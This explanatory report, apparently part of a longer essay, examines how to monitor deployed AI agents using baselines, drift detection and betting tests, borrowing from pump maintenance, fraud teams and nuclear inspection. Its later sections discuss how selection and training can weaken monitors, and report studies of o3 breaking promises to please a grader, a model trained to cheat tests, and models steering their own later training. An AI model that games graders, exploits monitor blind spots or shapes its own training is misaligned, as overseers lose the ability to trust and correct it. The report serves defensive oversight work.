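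### The assumption behind a threshold

Suppose an operator records 19 healthy runs and sets the alarm threshold at the highest CUSUM total that any of them reached. If nothing distinguishes the next healthy run from those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest total, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. With 15 healthy runs, the minimum that Dubey accepts, the chance is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so 15 runs are too few for a 5% limit even in ideal conditions.

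The runs in this example are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change how probable the data are. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) informally describes this as a data distribution that stays the same over time. Stationarity also requires behaviour to stay the same over time, but it lets each reading depend on earlier ones. Vibration readings from a pump at constant speed may be stationary without being exchangeable, because one high reading tends to follow another.

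Even with exchangeable runs, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the baselines the operator might have recorded. A baseline that happens to contain unusually calm runs could set the threshold too low. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator needs at least 59 independent healthy cases to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%, or 29 cases for a 10% limit. One of the four data sets Gao examined had only 23, too few to support either limit with that confidence.

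Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return text containing an attacker's instructions. The monitor read the agent's activations and predicted whether the agent would obey those instructions. Gao used 100 cases to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to at most 10% of cases, but the monitor raised false alarms in 18.7% of 75 cases built from new tasks. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The agent and the monitor were unchanged, so the new tasks were probably responsible, and more data from the old tasks would not have solved the problem.

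Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three ways in which data can change. Here they are for a monitor that reads the flight-booking agent's telemetry:

| Type of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The telemetry, but not what it indicates | More customers book for groups, so healthy runs are longer |
| Label shift | How common faults are | The payment service becomes unreliable |
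| Concept shift | What the same telemetry indicates | The airline starts requiring a passport check, so runs without one are now faulty |

A one-class detector may raise alarms about the group bookings, which are harmless. It can't detect the new passport rule, because an agent that ignores the rule produces the same telemetry as before.

### How engineers handle changing load and speed

Machines change their behaviour too, and engineers' standard remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each operating condition. Suppose a pump runs half the time at low speed, where its vibration averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half at high speed, where it averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the engineer mixes all the readings into one baseline, the mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is about 1.0, so a reading of 2.6 looks normal. But if the pump was running at low speed,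 2.6 is six standard deviations above the mean for that speed, and something is probably wrong.

The remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each operating condition. Researchers often test this approach on NASA's simulated jet engines, which run until they fail. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling*, a 2026 paper that uses these data, says that each flight cycle has 21 sensor measurements and three operating settings. In two of the four sets of engines, the operating condition changes from cycle to cycle.

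Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, studied these two sets. The settings fall into six clusters, which match the simulator's six operating conditions. For each sensor s in condition r, Adeel calculated the mean and standard deviation over the training engines and rescaled every reading x:

z = (x − μᵣₛ) / σᵣₛ

Adeel then used the rescaled readings to predict how many cycles each engine had left. On the harder set, this reduced a tree-based model's typical error from 30.4 cycles to 29.1. Keeping the original readings but comparing each one with the engine's earlier readings in the same condition reduced it to 28.1, though the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The gains are modest, probably because the model already received the three settings and could learn part of the correction itself. A simple linear model, which is less able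 to do that, improved by 2.3 cycles.

This works because the engine's operating condition is easy to measure and there are few conditions to learn. The smaller training set contains 53,759 cycles, or about 9,000 for each condition. When settings vary continuously, an engineer can instead fit a formula that predicts each sensor's reading from the settings, then monitor the difference between the actual and predicted readings. This also reduced the error when Adeel tried it.

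### Conditions an operator can't list

Some of an agent's operating conditions are just as easy to record, such as the model's version, its temperature setting and which tools are available. The task is harder to record because no instrument measures how ambiguous a customer's request is, and a customer can always ask for something new.

Even a rough list of conditions gets long quickly. If the booking agent handles 20 kinds of request in five languages with ten combinations of tools, it has 1,000 conditions. The operator would need 59,000 healthy runs, 59 for each condition, to justify a 5% threshold for every one, and the rarest conditions would take longest to reach 59. The operator could group similar conditions, but would then have to assume that healthy runs look alike across each group.

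Without separate baselines, an acceptable average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for some users. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that read the agent's text instead of its activations raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases at its stricter setting. All of them came from tasks in the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14%, but that figure is very uncertain because it rests on two false alarms. Several groups of tasks had too few cases for Gao to set a separate threshold.

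An agent with a narrow job, such as the clinic agent that TraceAegis monitored, is more like a jet engine because it operates under a short list of conditions. A general assistant that can browse the web and write code has no such list.

### Moving a monitor to a new model

Dubey tested what happens when the tasks stay the same and the model changes. Dubey fitted the monitor to healthy runs by Qwen 2.5 7B and then applied it to runs by Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and planted faults. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs. When Dubey refitted the monitor to Llama's healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

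The recovery shows that Llama's faults were detectable and that the old baseline caused the earlier failure. The baseline probably failed because Llama phrases its output differently from Qwen and spends a different amount of time on each step, so forecasts fitted to Qwen predicted even Llama's ordinary steps poorly. Dubey also moved the monitor from Qwen 7B to the smaller Qwen 3B and again found results close to chance. The cause is less clear there, because refitting raised the AUROC only to 0.556.

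Switching to another company's model is a bigger change than a typical update. Dubey did not test minor updates, but they can still matter. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer to 25.5% of the questions.

A monitor can raise many false alarms even when its baseline comes from runs with the same settings. In 55 runs at a high temperature, Dubey's monitor flagged 36% of the healthy runs, although its baseline came from runs at that temperature. High temperature makes healthy runs vary more, and the small baseline probably did not include enough of that variation.

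Refitting Dubey's monitor takes only seconds, but collecting new healthy runs can take much longer. An agent that handles 200 runs a day produces 59 in a few hours, though someone must still confirm that they are healthy. An agent that handles five runs a week needs 12 weeks to produce as many. If its provider updates the model every two months, the next update will always arrive before the new baseline is ready.

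Explicit checks avoid this problem because they have no baseline. The task determines whether a total is correct, so a new model doesn't change the rule. When Dubey applied the checks for totals and required tool calls unchanged to Llama, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. Ten healthy runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, which could be as high as 26%.

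### When the baseline is already faulty

Refitting also assumes that the new baseline is healthy, which was not true of NASA's original engine data. *A stacked deep convolutional neural network to predict the remaining useful life* (2021) explains that the engines were already degraded when the recordings began, so researchers could study how a fault grows but not when it starts. NASA later produced a second data set that begins with healthy engines.

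*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found a similar problem in language models. Three models each held 30 conversations of 100 turns, tracking a changing quantity such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn ended with a question that had one exact answer. The models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, 25% to 31% of the next 15, and about 10% after that.

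Accuracy collapsed even in the conversations where Şenol had kept question difficulty constant so that they could serve as the healthy reference. A monitor that learned its baseline from the first 20 turns would have treated most of the decline as normal. In most configurations, no threshold on accuracy itself could keep false alarms on the reference conversations to 5%.

Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers were misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies to the same question rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.98. An operator who judged the conversation by its stability would have seen a small improvement. Şenol suggests that a model can reason consistently from a wrong understanding of the situation.

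A comparison from outside the conversation revealed the problem. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state at every turn, the models answered 65% to 71% of questions correctly after turn 20. These models are older than the best now in use. A stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because even the hard questions were too easy for it, so the decline may come later in newer agents or require harder tasks.

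### Fixed and moving baselines

An operator who has a healthy baseline must decide whether to keep it or update it as the agent changes. Helm and colleagues compared these options on their simulated group of five agents. Ten of the 50 questions the agents discussed had answers that changed over time, as the weather does. Agents that did not prioritize recent information fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten questions, so the agents had to keep changing to do their job well.

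The fixed chart used limits calculated from time points 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, their values drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. The moving chart recalculated its limits from the latest 200 points, and most later values stayed inside them. However, recalculated limits can also adjust to a slow harmful change, so the chart may miss it.

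Helm and colleagues' theory assumes that healthy values are independent and come from a fixed distribution, which they acknowledge did not hold in their own simulation. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid the trade-off entirely, but they have proved this only for charts of this type.

As a compromise, the operator can change the baseline only at events they know about, as engineers do after replacing a part. When the operator installs a new model, the old limits expire, and a person approves a new set of healthy runs. Xie recommends something similar for guarantees, which operators may need to suspend and rebuild when an alarm shows that the system has entered a new regime. Between such events, a fixed chart can show how far the agent has moved from the last approved state. This approach takes more labour than a moving chart and works badly if the agent learns every day.

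### Betting against the baseline

Control charts usually require the engineer to know the distribution of healthy readings or to assume one. A newer family of methods replaces that distribution with ranks and bets. The first step is to rank a new run's anomaly score among the healthy ones. The result is a conformal p-value:

p = (number of scores at least as high as the new one, including itself) / (n + 1)

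If the operator has 99 healthy runs and the new run has the fifth-highest score of the 100, p is 0.05. The new run then joins the comparison set. If all the runs are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (after a small random adjustment for rounding and ties).

The second step is an imaginary bet that something has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth M of 1 and multiplies it after each run. One of the simplest bets is

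Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1.5 − pₜ)

A run with p = 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a run with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While the runs remain exchangeable, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of a lucky streak:

P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With an alarm at M = 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs, whereas a CUSUM will eventually raise one if it runs for long enough. This limit makes detection slower. Starting from a wealth of 1, nine runs in a row with p = 0.05 would raise the wealth to 28 and set off the alarm, but a single extreme run could not, because it multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5. Prinster and colleagues spread the wealth across several bets to react to different kinds of change.

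The guarantee matters because operators look at their dashboards repeatedly. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common practice of testing the latest scores at the 5% level every time a new one arrives. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with every test. Repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with about 3% for a betting test.

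*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to bet on. In one version, a language model reads the incoming text and proposes yes-or-no questions whose answers may have become more or less common. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%, this version quickly settled on the question of whether a review mentioned ambience. It detected the change only slightly more slowly than a detector that was given the direction of the change in advance.

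Their monitor estimates normal behaviour from a small set of healthy examples, and 30 were enough in their tests. Like a CUSUM's, its guarantee limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one. The proof holds only as the number of healthy examples grows very large.

Betting tests also work within a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test that compares, at each step, how likely the run's scores so far would be if it were going to fail with how likely they would be if it were going to succeed. The test raises an alarm when the ratio of the first probability to the second is high enough. The exact guarantee requires knowing both distributions. In practice, researchers estimate them and set the threshold on separate successful runs, so they still need a representative baseline.

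### What the guarantees leave out

For most of these tests, a false alarm is one raised when nothing has changed. If the booking agent's customers start asking about trains, the runs are no longer exchangeable, so a betting test that raises an alarm has worked correctly, though the operator may consider the alarm a waste of time. Xie doubts that exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for deployed language models, partly because sources of information change and providers update the models. Zhou and colleagues' method assumes that observations are independent, but the steps of an agent's run are not.

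Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to tolerate mild changes in the input. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital starts seeing more young adults, a group the training data covered well, WATCH gives the healthy cases from young adults more weight and raises no alarm. If the patients become much older than any in the data, WATCH raises an alarm because reweighting can't help. It also raises an alarm if a new infection makes the disease more severe in children, because the relation between age and risk has changed.

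This method is the closest statistical equivalent to the engine's separate baselines, but it needs more information than most agent operators have. It must estimate how the inputs have changed, and it needs the true outcome of each case. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, whereas the operator of a research agent may never learn which reports were wrong.

The guarantee is also only as useful as the score it's based on. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a betting test that decides when a model can stop reasoning and answer. Its guarantee limits how often the monitored signal triggers a stop by chance, but not how often the resulting answer is wrong.

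If a language model produces the score, the score can change while the agent stays the same. Li studied this problem with a judge, a model that graded other models' answers. Li's solution was to keep a fixed set of answers that people had already graded and have the judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. If the grades change, the judge must have changed, because the answers are the same. Factories check instruments in the same way, by measuring something whose value they already know.

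Li tested this by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded slightly more generously. With 200 fixed answers and one regraded for every five new items, the test detected the replacement in all 60 simulated streams of general answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 fixed answers and one regraded for every 20 new items, it detected only 7% of replacements. The method depends on the human grades remaining correct, so if a company changes its standard for a good answer, people have to grade the fixed answers again.

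### Copies of one model are not a fleet

Owners of many similar machines can also cope with changing conditions by comparing the machines with each other. Every turbine on a wind farm vibrates more on a windy day, but one that vibrates much more than its neighbours probably has a fault. Because the neighbours serve as the baseline, the owner doesn't need a separate one for every wind speed.

The arithmetic shows what this comparison can detect. Suppose machine i's reading xᵢ is the sum of an effect c that all the machines share and a part eᵢ of its own. Subtracting the fleet's average gives

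xᵢ − x̄ = (c + eᵢ) − (c + ē) = eᵢ − ē

The shared effect c disappears, which helps when c is the wind but hides the problem when c is a fault. Turbines can share a fault, for example if their bearings came from a bad batch, but each bearing has its own flaws and wears at its own rate. The batch therefore tends to fail over months, and the owner learns from the first failures that the other bearings are at risk.

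Copies of an agent have identical weights, so if an update makes the model more likely to invent prices, they all change at once and none stands out. A long record of good performance also gives less protection than it would for bearings, because thousands of bearings are separate products of the same factory, while thousands of runs by one model version all test a single product. Those runs are good evidence about that version on those tasks, but weak evidence about the next version.

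Zhou and colleagues studied a shared change of this kind at the University of California, San Francisco, where AI software drafts notes for doctors. After an update restructured the drafts and made them more concise, rheumatologists made fewer edits to reorganise them or remove unnecessary text. Comparing notes from before and after the update revealed the change, whereas comparing one doctor's notes with a colleague's would have shown little because both used the new version. Many of the rheumatologists considered the change an improvement, but Zhou and colleagues note that such updates often come unannounced.

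Comparing different models with each other can still miss a decline they share. The three models in Şenol's experiment came from different companies, yet their accuracy declined along almost identical curves. An operator who compared them with each other would have found nothing unusual at any point in the 100 turns.

Comparing copies of an agent is still useful for finding local faults. If 40 travel companies use the same booking agent and only one sees a rise in errors, the likely cause is something specific to that company, such as its payment service. If errors rise at all 40, the cause is more likely to be the model or a tool they share. But to detect a rise across all the copies, the operator has to compare the errors with an outside reference, such as last month's rate or a fixed set of tasks with known answers.

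Having many copies of an agent helps when comparing them with such a reference, because their conversations can be pooled. Şenol calculated that, with one conversation, a simple test on the last 20 turns has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to about 56%. With 18 conversations pooled, the test has the same chance of detecting a fall to about 75%. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that someone can check whether each one is right. A fixed set of tasks is designed to have checkable answers, but it can reveal a shared fault only if at least one task triggers it.

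## What changes when the monitored system can adapt?

A bearing doesn't react to being monitored, so a detector that caught 90% of bearing faults last year will probably catch about 90% next year if the pumps and their work stay much the same. This forecast can fail if the monitored system reacts to the monitor, or to the people and software that act on its readings. The reaction can make faults harder to detect while the charts show fewer signs of trouble.

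Adaptation comes in three degrees, and each breaks a different assumption behind machine monitoring:

| Degree | What happens | Example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | A controller corrects the effects of a fault | A worn pump runs faster to keep its flow steady | A fault changes the reading that the monitor watches |
| Selection | People or a training process keep the versions that raise fewer alarms | A company keeps the prompt with the fewest flagged runs | Future faults resemble the faults in the test |
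| Strategy | The system predicts what the monitor will do and acts on the prediction | A fare dodger travels when inspectors are off duty | When and how a fault occurs does not depend on the monitor |

A system needs some model of the monitor to adapt strategically, but not to adapt through compensation or selection. A thermostat can compensate, and selection can act on something as passive as a prompt.

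### Controllers that hide faults

Suppose a plant needs a flow of 100 cubic metres of water an hour. A controller reads the flow meter and adjusts the pump's speed to hold the flow at that target. As the impeller wears, it moves less water at any given speed, so the controller gradually speeds the pump up. In this simplified example, the pump's top speed is 1,200 turns a minute:

| Water moved at a given speed, compared with a new impeller | Pump speed | Flow |
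|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 1,111 | 100 |
| 84% | 1,190 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 96 |
| 70% | 1,200 | 84 |

As the pump gradually wears, it speeds up to maintain its flow, so a detector that monitors only flow can't detect the wear until the pump reaches its top speed. A detector that monitors speed could detect it much earlier.

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot steered against the uneven thrust, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this masked the approaching loss of control. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered it.

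An agent's harness can hide faults in a similar way. Suppose the flight-booking agent's harness tries each payment up to three times, and the payment service's failure rate rises from 2% to 30%. If the attempts are independent, only 2.7% of payments fail all three times. Completed bookings would fall slightly, while average attempts per payment would rise from 1.02 to 1.39.

Compensation is the easiest kind of adaptation to handle because the controller follows a known rule and evidence of the fault moves to another measurement. Engineers can therefore look for that evidence in the controller's commands as well as its results.

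### Keeping the versions with fewer alarms

Selection is harder to notice because it can look like improvement. Suppose a company tries two new versions of its booking agent and keeps the one that sets off fewer alarms. These figures are invented and ignore false alarms:

| Version | Runs that fail | Failures the monitor catches | Runs that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |
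| A | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| B | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |

The company would choose version B, which fails most often. Version B fails in ways the monitor can't detect, perhaps by inventing figures instead of repeating searches. This can happen even if nobody intended to hide anything and the agent doesn't know about the monitor. The company could discover the mistake by checking 500 randomly chosen runs of each version, whether or not the monitor had flagged them. It should find about 15 failures in version A and 30 in version B.

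The same thing can happen during training. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model that does what its developers intend can earn the same score as one that works out what the grader will reward and does that. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the scores give no basis for favouring one model over the other.

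Penalising bad behaviour may not solve this, because the model may learn only that the grader penalises that behaviour in that setting. In general, training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor.

### When an average stops being a forecast

A detection rate is an average over the faults in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of loops but only 20% of invented figures. On a test with 90 loops and 10 invented figures, its detection rate is 87.5%.

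If selection later removes most of the loops, so that the two faults become equally common, the same monitor will catch 57.5% of failures. If a system could choose the fault less likely to raise an alarm, the monitor would catch 20%. The monitor's detection rate for each fault is the same in all three cases.

For a system that can act strategically, the useful figure is the worst-case detection rate, which is the lowest rate for any fault the system could choose. But the operator can calculate it only for faults that someone has thought to test.

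### Intruders and fraudsters

Computer security teams have monitored strategic opponents for decades. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why these teams had made so little use of anomaly detection. Researchers had published many detectors that learned what normal network traffic looks like, but most systems in use searched for the signatures of known attacks. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding more examples of something familiar than at finding something new. Normal traffic also varies enormously, errors have serious consequences, and an unusual connection is not necessarily an attack. Detectors also face the low base rate that Axelsson described.

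They did not recommend giving up anomaly detection, but advised researchers to look for a narrowly defined kind of attack and to understand why a detector flags what it does. They thought few attackers would bother to study a particular detector, since most were looking for any vulnerable computer and could move on to another. Fixing many of a detector's ordinary defects was therefore more urgent than making it resistant to a sophisticated attacker.

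Fraud teams see their opponents adapt more directly. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how such teams work, based on experience at the travel company Booking.com. A model scores each transaction, as an anomaly detector would. Investigators examine suspicious cases and write rules to catch similar ones. A decision system then combines the rules with the model's scores and can allow a transaction, block it, send it to an investigator, or ask for more proof of identity.

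Tax and colleagues distinguish natural drift, in which genuine customers change their habits, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters change theirs because the company blocked them. Blocking also limits the data available for retraining. If the system blocks 180 payments, the company may never learn how many were fraudulent, because cardholders won't complain about payments that didn't go through. The frauds it does learn about are mostly those the model missed, so a new model trained on them would learn from a biased sample.

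One remedy is a control group. The company might exempt one in 20 of those 180 payments from automatic blocking and track what happens to those nine. Some teams also investigate a few cases because the model's prediction is uncertain. Both practices cost money or let some fraud through, but they show whether the model still works.

European payment data contain signs of this kind of adaptation. Since 2020, EU rules have required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which usually means two proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) said in *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* that authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule doesn't apply, though some of that gap may reflect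 other differences between the payments.

Fraudsters now often target payments exempt from authentication, or trick the account holder into approving the payment. In the second case, the authentication check works as designed, but the money is still stolen. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The new methods have therefore changed the kind of fraud more clearly than its rate.

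### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have gone furthest in combining anomaly detection with the assumption of an intelligent opponent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its main statistical tool is a balance of what should be in a plant and what is there. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, define the difference, called material unaccounted for (MUF), as

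MUF = I₀ + D − I₁

I₀ is the measured stock at the start of a period, D is the amount that came in minus the amount that went out, and I₁ is the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 880 kg and ends with 417 kg. It should have 420 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone took it, because every measurement contains some error. If the standard deviation is 1.2 kg for each stock measurement and 0.6 kg for each net flow measurement, the MUF has a standard deviation of 1.8 kg. Inspectors then set an alarm threshold, much as on a Shewhart chart. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate. At that rate, the threshold for this plant is about 4.2 kg, so a MUF of 3 kg would not raise an alarm.

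The IAEA most wants to detect the theft of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material that a country might be able to make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). The theft could be abrupt or spread over many months, and a test that is good at detecting one may be poor at detecting the other.

Suppose the plant draws up four balances a year. Inspectors could test each balance separately, or add all four and test the total once at the end of the year. When they add the balances, the three stock measurements in the middle of the year cancel out, because each one ends one period and begins the next. The total therefore has a standard deviation of only 2.1 kg. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each test, the chances of detecting the loss of 8 kg are:

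| How the plutonium leaves | Four separate tests | One test of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg in one period | About 98% | 94% |
| 2 kg in each of four periods | About 40% | 94% |

The separate tests are slightly better at detecting an abrupt theft, but their worst-case detection rate is much lower, and together they raise about four times as many false alarms. Avenhaus and Zamir model the choice of test as a game. The inspector picks a test, subject to a limit on false alarms, and the plant's operator picks the diversion plan that test is least likely to detect. If only the final result matters and the operator must fix the plan in advance, the inspector's best choice is to test the total.

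CUSUM also adds up small deviations, but engineers use it because many faults persist. The inspector uses the total because its detection rate doesn't depend on how the operator divides the theft.

If the theft happened in January, discovering it at the end of the year could still be too late. The IAEA therefore decides how often to inspect each material by estimating how long a country would need to turn it into weapon parts. This takes about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel. A pump's owner similarly uses the response time and the P-F interval to decide how often a technician takes readings.

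According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the numerical values for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. Combining the two goals is also mathematically difficult. When Avenhaus and Zamir gave early detection a value in their model and allowed the operator to abandon a theft halfway through, they could solve the equations only numerically.

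### Random checks and independent measurements

Statistical tests on a plant's records of its nuclear material are of little use if the plant has falsified them. IAEA inspectors therefore take their own measurements, check the plant's instruments, and use seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Similarly, a monitor can check the booking agent's reports against the airline's database.

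The IAEA also chooses some inspection dates at random and arrives at some plants with little or no notice. This makes it harder to plan around the inspections. Suppose four of the 100 containers in a store hold a worthless substitute, and an inspector has time to open 20. If someone placed the four at random, the inspector has about a 60% chance of opening at least one, whether by always opening the 20 nearest the door or by picking 20 at random. If someone who knows the inspector always starts at the door hides the four farther back, that routine will find none of them, while picking at random still gives about a 60% chance.

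A test with randomly placed substitutes would have found no difference between the two inspectors. Inspecting at random does not raise the average detection rate in such a test, but it prevents the worst case from being far below the average.

An inspector can open the right container and still miss the substitution, so the IAEA's figure for detection combines the chance of selecting a false item with the chance of recognising it. If each measurement detects a substitute 90% of the time, the chance of catching the fraud falls from 60% to about 55%. Similarly, an operator who reviews a random 20% of an agent's runs will catch fewer than 20% of the bad ones if some of them look normal.

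### How often to inspect

Inspecting everything is usually too expensive, so inspectors need to know how much checking is enough. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through a simple case on public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1.50. If passengers care only about money, the company and the passengers settle at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone:

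share of trips checked = fare / fine = 3 / 60 = 5%

share of passengers who don't pay = cost of a check / fine = 1.50 / 60 = 2.5%

At a 5% check rate, a fare dodger pays an average of €3 in fines per trip, the same as the fare. If 2.5% of passengers are fare dodgers, each check brings in an average of €1.50, which is what the check costs. Doubling the fine would halve both the number of checks and the number of fare dodgers.

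The share of fare dodgers in this game depends partly on the inspection system. A plant can estimate how often bearings fail and then choose a detector, but here the base rate changes when the company changes the fine or the cost of checking. An operator who changes the monitor but still calculates precision from last year's base rate could be badly wrong.

In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although the check rate was close to the model's recommendation. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, so the inspections were not as random as the model assumed.

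In a similar model of arms control, a country obeys a treaty if the chance of detection is high enough:

chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty)

The gain is what the country would get from an undetected violation, and the penalty is what it would lose if inspectors caught it. To deter a violation, inspectors need a detection rate above 75% if the gain is three times the penalty, but only above 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain. Krieger, in a presentation at an IAEA conference, therefore defines safeguards as effective when obeying the rules is the country's best strategy, which means an inspection system could succeed without ever detecting a violation.

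False alarms complicate this result because they harm both sides. If every country obeyed the treaty, inspectors would be tempted to stop checking, and then a country would gain by breaking it. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to announce a level of checking and commit to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. An operator could likewise commit to reviewing a fixed share of an agent's runs, chosen at random, even after a year without finding anything.

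Deterrence is much harder to apply to an agent. Nobody knows what, if anything, an agent would gain from misbehaving or what would count as a penalty for it, so an operator can't calculate the detection rate needed to deter misbehavior. Random selection and worst-case testing are still useful because they don't depend on the agent's motives.

### Do AI models respond to their graders?

There is good evidence that some AI models change their behaviour depending on what they believe a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

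They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
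|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Because the two copies of each version differed only in the documents, their beliefs about the grader and the company's leaders probably caused the gap. Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about things like quotation marks. The gap changed little during training when the documents contrasted two authorities that were not graders.

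They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues count a deployment monitor as one kind of grader, so their concern extends to monitoring. But these experiments measured whose preference a model followed, not whether it could evade a deployed monitor. They also used unfinished versions of the models without safety training and taught them the grader's preferences, whereas a deployed agent may have no accurate information about its monitor.

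A model can also reason incorrectly about what a grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but conclude that the test rewards following them. By the end of training, some models reasoned about tests so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested. An operator can't assume that a model with beliefs about its monitor will behave well when watched or badly when unwatched.

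Other evidence concerns a model's influence on its own training. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, models sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how it will affect later versions, and in some cases describe those versions as their future selves. This is closer to strategy than to selection, because the model considers how it will change. A model that behaved this way could preserve bad goals as easily as good ones. But influencing a later version is different from escaping detection, so this doesn't show a model evading a deployed monitor either.

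### Most agent failures are not strategic

Most known agent failures fit the maintenance model better than the inspection game. An agent that repeats a search, gives up on a customer or adds two prices incorrectly gains nothing from avoiding detection. Anthropic reported that even the more serious cases in its internal traffic looked like attempts to finish the user's task.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* offers a similar explanation for recent incidents. It distinguishes between knowing what an action would cause and weighing those consequences when choosing it. After trying for a long time to get past an obstacle, an agent may give little weight to consequences it could describe if asked. Such an agent can do great damage without any strategy, and a monitor that detects the pattern once may well detect it again.

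An agent also has fewer opportunities to adapt than a fraudster. A fraudster remembers which payments the bank blocked last week, but an agent with fixed weights and no notes between runs starts each run with no record of earlier alarms. Its response to the monitor can't improve until someone changes the model, the prompt or the harness. Between such changes, a detection rate measured on the agent's real failures may be a reasonable forecast of the rate on similar work.

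This argument is strong for ordinary failures, but it has two limits. First, selection during each update can shift failures towards those the monitor misses, even if the agent has no strategy and every failure is an honest mistake. An operator can check for this by reviewing random runs after each update and recalculating the detection rate. Second, a strategic failure would be rare and might look normal, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. An operator can reasonably start from the maintenance assumptions for ordinary failures and correct them with random reviews, but the average detection rate on past failures is the wrong figure to rely on for deliberate misbehaviour, even if every known failure has been a mistake.

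## What should be done after an alarm, and does it pay?

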